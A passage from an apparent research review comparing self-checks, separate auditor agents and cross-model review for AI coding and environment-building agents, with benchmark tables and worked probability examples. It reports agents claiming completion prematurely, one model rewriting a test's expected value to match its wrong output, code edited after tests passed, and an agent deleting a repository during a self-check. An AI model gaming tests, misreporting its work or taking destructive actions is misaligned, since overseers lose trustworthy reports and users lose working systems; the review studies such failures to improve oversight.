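| Qwen3.7-Max | +8.3 | +19.0 | +2.3 | 0.0 |
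| Qwen3.8-Max | +8.0 | +10.7 | +1.1 | +4.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +11.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +17.9 | +9.5 | +4.6 | +6.9 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | +1.2 | +3.6 | +9.2 | +3.4 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 0.0 | −1.2 | +3.4 | +17.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | +7.1 | +7.1 | +11.5 | +13.8 |

Review did better in seven of the 14 pairs and worse in five, with two ties. On SWE-bench, much of review's average gain comes from Kimi-K2.7-Code, which gained 13.8 to 20.7 points under the four review designs. Without that model, the average gain is 1.9 to 4.8 points for the review designs and 6.7 points for the early rejection message.

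Across both benchmarks, separate review lowered a model's score in 5 of 56 combinations of model and design, compared with 27 of 112 for completion gates. Ten of the 13 self-checking designs lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's Terminal-Bench score. The early rejection message did not lower any model's score on either benchmark.

Self-checks can do harm by changing the work being tested. One Terminal-Bench task, git-multibranch, asks for a server that publishes web pages from two branches of a code repository. When asked to recheck its work, Kimi-K2.7-Code published test content to both branches, left it there and failed the task. In another run, Qwen3.7-Max was told at the start to test its work, and it deleted the repository to prepare for a fresh test. This also removed the script that publishes the pages, and the agent's attempt to rebuild everything failed. Both models passed the task in runs without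 the added checks. The separate auditor is allowed to write test files only in a temporary folder, which reduces this risk.

### What the auditor sees

The four review designs differ in how the auditor works and what it receives. A task-first auditor works from the requirements alone, while a claim-guided auditor also tries to disprove each of the agent's claims, such as "tested" or "done". Either type can receive only the agent's changes or the whole trajectory, which also includes the agent's reasoning, messages and actions. A task-first auditor that receives the trajectory still sees the agent's claims, but it is instructed not to trust them.

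| Auditor | Material | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-first | Changes | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Claim-guided | Changes | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Task-first | Trajectory | +9.5 | +3.9 |
| Claim-guided | Trajectory | +8.4 | +6.1 |

The design with the largest gain on Terminal-Bench has the smallest gain on SWE-bench. Trajectories helped both auditors on Terminal-Bench, but on SWE-bench they helped the claim-guided auditor and hurt the task-first one. Averaged across the two benchmarks, the gains range from 5.5 to 7.3 points, so there is little reason to prefer one design on accuracy.

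Even the order within Terminal-Bench is uncertain. The claim-guided auditor that saw only changes has a baseline of 56.8%, compared with 55.1% for the other designs. Its agents finished at 62.7%, slightly above the 62.0% for the task-first auditor with the same material, but its reported gain is smaller.

These results don't settle whether an auditor should read the builder's reasoning. Ma and colleagues withheld it in LongHorizon-Harness, and the Gym-Anything tool also withholds it. An auditor that reads the reasoning may accept a mistake because of it, but may also learn that the agent skipped a test or guessed at an ambiguous requirement. Reading the trajectory raised the auditor's cost by 29% to 43%. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing only the task and the changes by default.

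### Visual and interactive work

Automatic tests are a poor way to judge whether a game is playable or a scene looks right. Zhang and colleagues therefore had people from a company data team compare results on 18 further tasks, including a brick-breaking game, a spreadsheet and a 3D desk scene. For each task, a rater saw one result from a run with added checks and one from a run without, and did not know which was which. The net preference is the share of comparisons the checked version won minus the share it lost.

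The three self-checking designs in this test scored −3.2, −3.2 and +2.7 points. Claim-guided review scored +21.2 when the auditor saw the changes, but +13.2 when it saw the trajectory. When the instructions also required the auditor to look at the rendered result, these scores rose to +23.8 and +21.6. For anything that moves, the auditor had to capture two moments well apart in time and compare them, because a single screenshot doesn't show whether an animation is running or frozen.

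Qwen3.8-Max accounts for much of this advantage. Its net preferences were between +71 and +92 under the four review designs, and the paper doesn't explain why. Without this model, the averages fall to between +3.6 and +12.7, which is still above the self-checking designs.

### What changed besides the auditor

Qwen3.7-Plus audited every coding model's work, and no design had a coding model audit its own work in a fresh context. Moving from self-checking to separate review therefore changed the role, the context and the model at once. The gains could come from an auditor that had not seen the work develop, from a model with different weaknesses, or from both.

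The instructions also changed, from a few sentences at most in a completion gate to a long procedure for the auditor, which has to list every requirement, recalculate expected answers and distrust any check that a wrong answer could also pass. The coding agent then receives a specific complaint instead of a general request. A fairer self-check would give the coding agent the same procedure in its own context. A second condition could run the same model with that procedure in a new session. Planting known faults in the work can also help separate these causes.

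The published cases show that a separate auditor isn't always necessary to find a fault. In the task regex-log, the agent must write a search pattern that finds dates in log lines that also contain an internet address. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a pattern that passed all 39 of its own tests but failed the benchmark because it missed dates that came before the address. In another run, the auditor tested such a line and reported the miss, so the agent repaired the pattern and passed. In a third run, the agent received the false rejection message, tested more cases and found the same fault by itself.

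The auditor's report is most useful when the agent wouldn't have thought of the test. Qwen3.7-Max translated a banking program from COBOL, an old business language, into Python and checked both valid and invalid transactions. When the auditor tried a payment larger than the balance, the Python version wrote a minus sign that the original omits, which made the record one character too long. The agent reproduced the fault, fixed it and passed. In a run without added checks, it declared success after its own comparisons but failed.

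### More rounds and more auditors

The study also varied the amount of review on Terminal-Bench, using the claim-guided auditor that sees only changes. In later rounds, the auditor receives its earlier checklist but must list the requirements from scratch and test the current version. When several auditors work in parallel roles, none sees the others' findings, and a single objection sends the work back.

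| Review | Tasks solved | Cost per trial |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| One auditor, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One auditor, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |
| Two auditors, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four auditors, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |

Most of the gain from extra rounds came in the second, which gives some support to Gym-Anything's default of two. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%. Four auditors almost matched four rounds at 19% lower cost, because the agent received all the objections together and revised once.

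### Why self-checks pass faulty work

Finite element analysis calculates how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into many small pieces. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave agents 17 programming tasks of this kind. The agents used six models in two harnesses, where they could run code, write tests and revise. Of the 926 programs they submitted, 249 (27%) failed an independent comparison with reference results, although all 249 came from agents that had run some checks of their own.

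A panel of three models labelled the weaknesses in those checks, using categories that the researchers developed partly by reading failed runs. A trial can have several labels.

| Weakness in the agent's checks | Trials | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few conditions tested | 182 (73.1%) | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| Only general properties checked | 175 (70.3%) | GLM-5.2 took symmetry and similar properties as proof that its numbers were right |
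| Code and reference calculation share an unvalidated assumption or error | 71 (28.5%) | Kimi K3 misread a material property in both the program and the expected results |
| Test changed to fit the output | 30 (12.0%) | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| Code changed after the last test | 15 (6.0%) | GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula after its tests had passed |
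| Test too lenient | 11 (4.4%) | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was measuring |

The shared error is another form of the "travel claims for March" misreading, and an auditor can catch it only by reading the task differently. Kimi K3's own tests passed, but its program failed four of the five independent checks.

The two most common weaknesses don't depend as directly on who does the checking. An auditor with a narrow checklist could also test only a cube. A separate agent may still help by thinking of other cases, but better instructions to the original agent could also help with this. A harness can simply reject code that changed after its last test. One of the two harnesses required the latest run to finish without an error but didn't check that the agent submitted the code it had run, and 14 of the 15 such cases occurred there.

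These percentages describe only failed submissions. Hamdi and colleagues did not label the checks in successful ones, so agents that got the answer right may have tested just as little. The labels are also uncertain, because the three models assigned identical sets of labels in only 104 of the 249 cases and a fourth model decided the rest.

The results led Hamdi and colleagues to try a separate tester. It received the task description and a compiled version of the program, but not the source code or the coder's conversation. It wrote its own tests, kept them for later versions and decided when to submit. The coder saw written feedback and the names of failed tests, but not the test files, which is close to what Sion and April recommend.

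With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, 79 of 85 submissions were correct, compared with 70 when GPT-6 Astra wrote each program in a single response without running it. With the roles reversed, 75 were correct, one more than Claude Fable 5.1 achieved in single responses. Neither model was tested alone in a harness where it could run and test its own code, so the effect of the tester can't be separated from the effect of running the program. Hamdi and colleagues call the experiment exploratory.

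In a separate experiment, models wrote tests that had to accept a correct program and reject deliberately faulty ones. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best programmer of the 15 models, with 87.1% of its single responses correct, but only 49.9% of its tests met this standard. GPT-6 Astra had the highest share of tests that did, at 82.6%. A model's skill at building is therefore a poor predictor of its skill at checking, and a team choosing an auditor should measure checking skill directly.

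### Auditing attempts at Gym-Anything tasks

Aggarwal and colleagues also used an audit agent while a model was solving tasks, which they call test-time auditing. Solvers often reported success before they had finished. When the solver, Gemini 3 Flash, reported that a task was finished, a separate vision-language model reviewed all the screenshots from the attempt. If it judged the task incomplete, it described what was missing, and the solver continued.

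The auditor did not receive the solver's reasoning because Aggarwal and colleagues found that seeing it biased the auditor's verdict, though they give no figures for the bias. The screenshots were better evidence than the folders in the environment audits because the solver did not choose which screenshots to keep.

On the 200 tasks of CUA-World-Long, auditing raised the pass rate from 11.5% (23 tasks) to 14.0% (28 tasks), with a limit of 2,000 steps in both conditions. Aggarwal and colleagues report no uncertainty estimate for this result, and five tasks is a small difference. Even if only five tasks changed outcome, all five would change in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time. The evidence is weaker if some tasks also went from passing to failing.

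The comparison also lacks a condition in which the solver is only told that it hasn't finished. In the coding study, that message alone raised the score by several points, and here too it would have kept the solver from stopping early. So the five extra tasks may be due to what the auditor saw in the screenshots or just to the additional work.

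## Whether a fresh context or a different model makes an auditor independent

A fresh context and a different model address different causes of missed faults. An agent that switches from building to auditing but keeps its context still has its own explanation of why the work is right. A new session of the same model lacks that explanation but has the same habits. If the model misreads "travel claims for March", a new session will probably misread it the same way. A different model may not, unless the wording misleads most readers.

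Using a different model can also take more work than using a fresh context, which requires only a second session. A different model may require a second supplier and new prompts, and it may be worse at auditing.

### Correlated failure

Engineers faced this problem decades ago in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote picks the majority's answer. The method depends on the versions failing on different inputs. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million.

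Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of another program that had already passed several million tests.

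Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the rest gave the right result on more than 99% of the inputs. Yet on some inputs, eight programs failed together. Even if each program had failed independently on 1% of inputs, the chance of seeing such an input in a million tests would have been only about 1 in 5,000.

Knight and Leveson suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, such as boundary cases. In questionnaires, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts were most difficult, which fits this explanation. Some advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

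Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with the original specification and AI agents in place of students. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The shared faults were concentrated in a few hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

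Combining programs still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote of three failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 must have failed on an average of about 416 inputs, almost all of the 429 on which at least two programs failed together. Voting seems to have removed either all of the shared failures or almost none, depending on whether two of the three programs had the same fault.

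An auditor looks for faults instead of writing a rival program, but the same reasoning applies. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, adapts an older model of program failures to a builder and a checker. Let b(x) be the probability that the builder introduces a certain kind of fault in situation x, and t(x) the probability that the checker misses it. If the two work separately, the probability that a fault gets past both is

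P = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t),

where E is the average over all situations. The product of the averages is what independence would predict. The covariance is positive when the situations that are hard for the builder are also hard for the checker.

As an invented example, suppose that half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. The creation agent introduces a fault in 2% of the easy tasks and 18% of the hard ones. The auditor misses 10% of faults in easy tasks and 50% in hard ones. The averages are 10% and 30%, so independence would predict an undetected fault in 3% of tasks. The actual figure is

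0.5 × 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.18 × 0.50 = 0.046,

or 4.6%. These two agents need not share a model or a context for this to happen. It is enough that both find the same tasks hard.

Ghanem proposes measuring the effect by dividing the auditor's miss rate on the builder's own faults by its miss rate on faults that someone else planted. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio indicates shared blind spots. In the example, the auditor misses 46% of the builder's faults and would miss 30% of faults spread evenly over the tasks, so the ratio is about 1.5. The ratio describes a pair of agents, so an auditor can be independent of one builder but not of another.

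### What two models still share

Ghanem lists six things that a builder and a checker can share. Giving the checker a fresh context removes very few of them, and using a model from another company removes only some.

| Shared by builder and checker | Does a fresh context remove it? | Does another company's model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No | Mostly not, because companies train on much of the same public text and code |
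| Base model | No | Often, but one model may derive from another |
| Training procedure and company | No | Yes |
| Tools, prompts and sources | Only the builder's conversation | No |
| Method of checking | No | No, if both rely on a model's judgement |
| Standard to check against | No | No, if both use the same specification or checklist |

Some evidence indicates that the first row matters. Ghanem cites a study of about 331,000 C programs in which nine models made broadly the same coding errors. He also cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If that holds for audits, two leading models from different companies may be less independent than expected.

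Checking with commands can get around the problem of shared training. A short command that looks for expenses.xlsx gives the same answer whichever model runs it. Ghanem prefers such tools where they exist, but they find only the faults they were written to find. They cannot be used to determine what the person who commissioned the expenses task meant by the instruction.

### Gym-Anything's comparison on ten applications

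Aggarwal and colleagues argue that a separate auditor removes self-confirmation bias and that its audits are more detailed and accurate than self-review. To support this, they compared same-model and cross-model audits of ten applications, using the same prompt and checklist, but they don't name the second model. Both kinds of audit found all the critical issues. The cross-model audits found 2.1 extra issues per environment, most of them less serious.

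This comparison tests a change of model. In both audits the auditor was a separate agent, so the comparison cannot show how either audit would differ from a self-check. Testing that would require a third condition in which the creation agent applied the same checklist to its own work. The result also weakens the claim that separate roles remove the bias. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude from it that a model remains less likely to challenge its own earlier output, even when the prompt tells it to be suspicious.

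Their best example is OpenELIS, a system for managing medical laboratories. Both auditors found that one task was impossible, because it asked the solver to validate laboratory results and the system contained none. They disagreed about the patient data. The same-model auditor rated it "GOOD" and described the names as realistic for countries where laboratories use the software. The cross-model auditor opened the script that loads the data and found a list of patients typed into the code. According to the script's comments, which cited the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the data came from real-world population patterns, but the script used no outside source.

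The checklist told both auditors to ignore comments and to reject invented data, so the same-model auditor had failed to follow its instructions. Using a different model was one way to catch this. A more specific checklist item, such as "open the script that loads the data and name its source", might also have worked and would have cost less, but Aggarwal and colleagues did not test one.

The cross-model auditor also detected that the loading script had failed to find the test for creatinine, which laboratories measure to assess kidney function. This finding is useful whatever its cause, because the failure might have made one of the tasks partly impossible.

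Other extra findings were more mixed. In Visallo, a program for investigative analysis, the cross-model auditor found that a task's file was supposed to be on the desktop, but the setup script put it in another folder. Anyone can confirm that defect. The auditor also reported two software versions that might not work together, which it could have tested, and a download from an unofficial source, which is a future risk.

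In Mattermost, a messaging program, the extra findings included a judgement about realism, that the sample messages had no threaded conversations or reactions. They also included a missing start-state screenshot for one task, which is by far the most severe kind of issue under the audit prompt. So whether both auditors found everything critical depends on who assigned the severity.

Aggarwal and colleagues do not say how many of the extra issues people confirmed, so some may be false alarms. They also don't say how many issues only the same-model auditor found. They did not include a second same-model audit for comparison, which would probably have found something new as well, because two runs of one model rarely produce identical reports. The 2.1 extra issues may therefore come partly from auditing a second time.

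### Seeded faults in three small services

Sion and April avoided the problem of unconfirmed issues by using seeded faults, which are defects deliberately put into a correct program. They used three small Python services: one for documents and payments, one for room booking and one for equipment loans. Each had a specification with ten requirements and a correct reference program. Each of the 46 faulty versions differed from its reference program in one place, and passed a small set of visible tests but failed a hidden set. Sion and April wrote the documents service themselves, and two models that took no other part in the study wrote the others.

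The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the specification and the visible tests, and wrote a program and its own tests. A separate verifier then wrote further tests in up to two phases:

- In Phase A, it saw the specification and the name of the class or function to test, but not the program. Sion and April froze these tests before the next phase.
- In Phase B, it could read the program and add tests. It also received up to six slightly altered copies of the program that its tests had failed to catch, so that it could write tests for them.

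The verifier was either a new Claude Sonnet 5.5 session or GPT-5.5, a model from another company. Sion and April repeated the process five times for each service and measured how many seeded faults each set of tests detected. They excluded any test that rejected the correct reference program.

| Author of the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | Extra tokens per run |
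|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 0 |
| Same model, Phase A only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 67,000 |
| Same model, Phase B only | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 76,000 |
| Same model, both phases | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 126,000 |
| GPT-5.5, both phases | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 70,000 |

Sion and April had registered two comparisons in advance. Across the 46 faults, the same-model verifier with both phases detected 11 more often than the builder's tests did, one less often and 34 equally often. If the 12 untied faults were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability

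2 × (12 + 1) / 2¹² ≈ 0.006.

Against GPT-5.5, the same-model verifier did better on 13 faults, worse on none and equally well on 33.

Most of the faults that accounted for the difference involved interactions between requirements. For example, a payment service can use a key to recognise repeated requests so that it doesn't charge the customer twice. The specification tied this key to the user, and one seeded fault tied it to the login session instead. The builder had implemented the rule correctly but never tested it. The builder's tests missed this fault and a similar one in all ten opportunities, while the same-model verifier with both phases caught them in six.

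This is good evidence that a separate session can write more thorough tests than the builder did, but weaker evidence that the fresh context was the reason. The verifier also had a different role, a two-phase procedure and, in Phase B, the altered programs to guide it. A builder given the same procedure and extra tokens might have caught some of these faults too. The result for Phase A alone comes closer to isolating the effect of a new session, because the verifier had only the specification. Even then, the builder had to write a program as well as tests.

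Phase A also made the same-model verifier more likely to ask about gaps in the specification. Sion and April had left five points in the documents specification open on purpose. In most runs that began with Phase A, the verifier asked about two of them, including whether an empty payment key is valid. It never did so when it started by reading the program, even in a fresh context. Reading one answer in the code may have kept it from noticing that the specification allowed several. GPT-5.5 did not raise these questions either.

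Sion and April tested only one model from another company, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of a different company from the effect of a weaker tester. GPT-5.5 also used little more than half as many tokens, so it may simply have done less work.

More importantly, the builder's final program was correct in all 15 runs. A different model should be most useful when the builder has misread the specification and a second copy of the same model would misread it too. That never happened here, so the study could not measure this benefit. It measured how well each set of tests would protect a correct program against later damage.

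Some of the verifiers' tests were what Sion and April call false oracles, tests that reject correct behaviour. These first appeared to make up 7% to 11% of the tests, but most were valid tests that the experiment's own software had run incorrectly, a problem the builder had pointed out in one run. The corrected share was 0.7% to 2.3%. Because a single false oracle is enough to block a correct program, tests from the two-phase same-model verifier would still have done so in 8 of the 15 runs. Tests from GPT-5.5 would have done so in none. The same-model verifier may therefore have a higher detection rate partly because it is stricter in general.

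The sample is also effectively smaller than 46 faults, because only 12 of them distinguished the builder's tests from the same-model verifier's, and those 12 came from two services. In the third service, equipment loans, both detected the same 14 of 15 faults every time. Correcting the software error did not change the conclusions. Results from three small services are still weak evidence about large programs.

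### Planted errors in code, tutorials and talks

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 30 Korean-language pieces: ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten talk scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and, according to the run logs, also planted five errors in each: a wrong fact, an inconsistency, missing context handling, poor recovery from failure and a missing function.

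Song compared ten kinds of review, running 90 sessions of each. In four, the reviewer was the model that had produced the work. In the other six, the reviewer was GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash, with or without the request that had led to the work. In the table, recall is the share of planted errors that a review found, and precision is the share of its findings that matched a planted error. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

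| Reviewer | Sees original request | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same session | Yes | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Same model, second review in same session | Yes | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Same model, new session | Yes | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same model, new session | No | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
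| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |

A fresh context made little difference. Reviewers in a new session without the request scored 1.5 points higher than reviewers in the original session, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reviewers in a new session with the request scored 3.3 points lower than those in the original session. This is arguably the closer comparison, since both could see the request. Only the second review in the same session was significantly worse than a review in a new session without the request.

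Using a different model did not clearly improve the overall score either. GPT-5.4 found more planted errors than the same model in a new session, but it also raised more false alarms, and its lead in F1 was not significant. When neither saw the request, GPT-5.4 made about five unmatched findings per review and the same model made about three, based on a rough calculation from the averages.

Some of the unmatched findings may have been correct, because Song counted any real defect outside the planted set as a false alarm. Others came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Using keywords, Song classed 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from other models as errors of this kind. In 136 of them, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool connected with the model that produced the work did not exist. An environment auditor could make a similar mistake about a menu added to the software after the auditor's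 training ended.

The clearest advantage of a different model came from combining reviews. In the first run, a same-model review in a new session found 56 of the 150 errors, and a GPT-5.4 review found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found

56 + 64 − 35 = 85,

or 56.7%. Two same-model reviews in new sessions found 64 errors together, or 42.7%, and this difference was significant. However, two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, with 76 errors against 82 on the 29 pieces of work where all the reviews had succeeded. The gain may therefore come largely from including a stronger reviewer.

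The two models were not independent. They found 56 and 64 of the 150 errors, with 35 in common, while independent reviewers would be expected to have about 24 in common (56 × 64 / 150). Like Knight and Leveson's students, they tended to miss the same difficult cases. Two sessions of the same model overlapped more. Both sessions found about 52% of the errors that either found, compared with 46% for that model and GPT-5.4. Even so, each session missed many errors that the other found.

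The ranking also differed by type of work. On tutorials, all six conditions with a different model scored higher than all four with the same model. On code, the same model in a new session had the highest F1, at 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request. Its lead came from raising fewer false alarms, as GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the errors. Song did not test these differences for significance.

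Problems with the records make the comparisons less certain. The 360 same-model sessions have no raw output, because another session copied their findings into files, and nobody recorded the exact prompts. In one run, 92% of the finding descriptions also appeared word for word in the script that wrote those files. Song could not confirm that the model had produced these descriptions and excluded that run, along with 14 failed sessions from other models. The remaining same-model records are unverified. An earlier report found a significant advantage for a new session over self-review, but it disappeared in this fuller analysis.

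The scoring could count a finding on the right line of a file as correct even if it described a different problem. Twenty of the 30 same-model reviews in the first run were in English, but the scoring program looked for Korean keywords, so it may have missed some valid findings. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files in its working folder, and there is no record of which folder that was. None of its findings mentions an answer file, but Song cannot rule out that it had access to one.

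Chance also played a large part. Three runs of the same reviewer in new sessions found 56, 37 and 29 errors. The combined result of 56.7% is the highest for mixed pairs, and other runs went as low as 44.7%.

### Why the results differ

A different model found more issues in Gym-Anything, fewer seeded faults in Sion and April's study, and partly different errors in Song's. Much of this could come from the skill of the particular reviewers. In Song's study, F1 ranged from 24.0% to 32.3% across the models from other companies, while the original session and a new one differed by only 1.5 points. A team that switches its auditor to an unfamiliar model may therefore lose more in skill than it gains in independence.

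The kind of defect may also matter. The same-model auditor of OpenELIS wrongly accepted the creation agent's description of its data. Sion and April's verifier saw no such description in Phase A, so a bias towards the builder's claims would have had little effect. Song's results loosely fit this explanation, since different models did best on tutorials, which are largely statements to check. But nobody has tested whether a different model helps more with claims than with code, and the reviewers' skills could also explain Song's pattern.

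The studies also counted different things. Gym-Anything counted reported issues, whether or not anyone had confirmed them. Sion and April counted known faults that valid tests detected, and excluded invalid tests from the score. Song's F1 penalised every finding outside the planted set. An auditor that reports many issues would score well on the first measure, might score well on the second and could score badly on the third.

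None of the three studies measured independence from the builder in Ghanem's sense, because measuring that requires the builder's own mistakes as well as planted ones. Sion and April's builder made no mistakes in its final programs. All the errors in Song's study were planted. Gym-Anything's auditors examined a creation agent's real mistakes, but there was no complete list of those mistakes to compare with the audits.

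A team could collect such a list for environments by recording the faults found when people or agents attempt the tasks. It could then plant faults of similar difficulty in sound environments and run a same-model auditor and a different-model auditor on both sets. Suppose the same-model auditor misses 40% of the creation agent's own faults and 20% of the planted ones, while the different-model auditor misses 30% of each. A test with only planted faults would favour the same-model auditor, even though the different-model auditor catches more of the creation agent's own faults.

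## How often audit agents accept bad work and reject good work

The number of issues an auditor reports is a poor measure of how good the auditor is. Aggarwal and colleagues counted 2.1 extra issues per environment in cross-model audits, but some of these may be false alarms. Even a count of confirmed issues leaves out those the auditor missed.

An auditor's false acceptance rate is the share of defective environments it passes, and its false rejection rate is the share of sound environments it fails. Measuring these rates requires knowing, independently of the auditor, which environments are defective. Neither rate means much without the other, since an auditor that accepts everything has a false rejection rate of zero.

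### A worked example

Suppose a creation agent builds 1,000 environments and 400 of them are defective. The auditor accepts 20% of the defective ones and rejects 10% of the sound ones. It therefore accepts 80 defective and 540 sound environments, so 12.9% of the accepted environments (80 / 620) are defective.

Suppose each environment must also pass a second auditor with the same error rates. If the two auditors' errors are independent, the second passes 16 of the 80 defective environments and 486 of the 540 sound ones. If the second auditor always makes the same judgements as the first, it passes all 620.

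| Audits required | Defective, accepted | Sound, accepted | Sound, rejected | Defective share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 600 | 0 | 40.0% |
| One | 80 | 540 | 60 | 12.9% |
| Two, with independent errors | 16 | 486 | 114 | 3.2% |
| Two, with identical errors | 80 | 540 | 60 | 12.9% |

Agents tend to miss the same hard cases, so the results for a real pair of auditors would probably fall between the last two rows. The independent second audit also nearly doubles the number of sound environments rejected.

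The share of defects among accepted environments depends on the creation agent as well as the auditor. If d is the share of environments that are defective before the audit, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate, the share after one audit is

d × a / (d × a + (1 − d) × (1 − r)).

With the same auditor, the share of accepted environments that are defective is 2.4% if 10% of all environments were defective before the audit, and 47% if 80% were. A mediocre auditor can therefore still leave a low defect rate if the builder is good.

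### Reviews of matched right and wrong code

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how often ten models accepted wrong code and rejected correct code as reviewers. The models had first worked as programmers, each making series of 20 requested changes to open-source Python projects. A change counted as correct if it passed hidden tests from the project's history. For each model, Cuadron and Gupta paired each of 109 wrong implementations with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model.

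Each of the ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations, for 21,800 reviews in total. The reviewer worked in a fresh container, did not know who had written the code, and could write and run tests before accepting, rejecting or abstaining.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs told apart correctly | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% | 0.01 |
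| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.6% | 57.1% | 8.3% | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 9.7% | 0.08 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | 3.7% | −0.02 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% | 0.04 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% | 0.05 |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% | 0.03 |

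Youden's J is the share of wrong code rejected plus the share of correct code accepted, minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for a reviewer that decides by tossing a coin, even a biased one. The auditor in the worked example has a J of 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7, far above any model in the table. Reviews that ended without a verdict count as neither acceptances nor rejections, which lowers J for some models.

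The three GPT models accepted much less of the wrong code than the other models did, but also much less of the correct code. GPT-6 Astra accepted 40.4% of the wrong code and at most 41.6% of the correct code, so its verdict carried almost no information. An auditor with these rates would reject 589 of the 1,000 hypothetical environments, and 39.3% of those it accepted would be defective, compared with 40% before the audit. With Claude Opus 5.5's rates, 35.8% of the accepted environments would be defective.

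The matched pairs suggest that the verdicts depended more on the request than on the code. GPT-6 Astra accepted the right implementation and rejected the wrong one in 8.6% of pairs, and did the reverse in about 7%. In nearly all the other pairs, it gave both implementations the same verdict. Based on its error rates, it would have judged about 25% of pairs correctly if its two verdicts in each pair had been independent. Claude Opus 5.5 also gave the same verdict to both implementations in most pairs, but when its verdicts differed, it accepted the right one about five times in six.

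Running the code helped reviewers very little. In 94% to 98% of reviews, the reviewer's own tests ran and exercised the implementation, but counting only those reviews changes no error rate by more than two percentage points. For the best reviewer, the correct implementation passed the tests and the wrong one failed them in 12.8% of pairs.

Several models also accepted wrong code more often when they had written it themselves. The GPT reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations and 37% to 52% of other models'. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of others'. The gap was about five percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, and the remaining four models showed no clear difference. The reviewers did not know which model had written the code, so they cannot have been favouring a familiar name. They may have recognised their own style, or interpreted the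 request the same way when reviewing the code as when writing it.

This gap is weaker support for cross-model audits than it first appears. The GPT reviewers also rejected 45% to 61% of other models' correct code, compared with 14% to 34% of their own. They were mostly stricter with other models' code overall, and only slightly better at telling correct code from incorrect code.

The labels "wrong" and "correct" depend on the hidden tests, so a reviewer may be marked wrong for rejecting code with a real flaw that the tests don't cover, or for accepting a reasonable reading of an unclear request. Language models wrote the specifications from the tests, and no person has yet reviewed those specifications. When Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from the specification alone, the developers' correct code passed those tests only 30% to 56% of the time. Either the models wrote faulty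 tests or the specifications left details open, and both would make reviewing harder.

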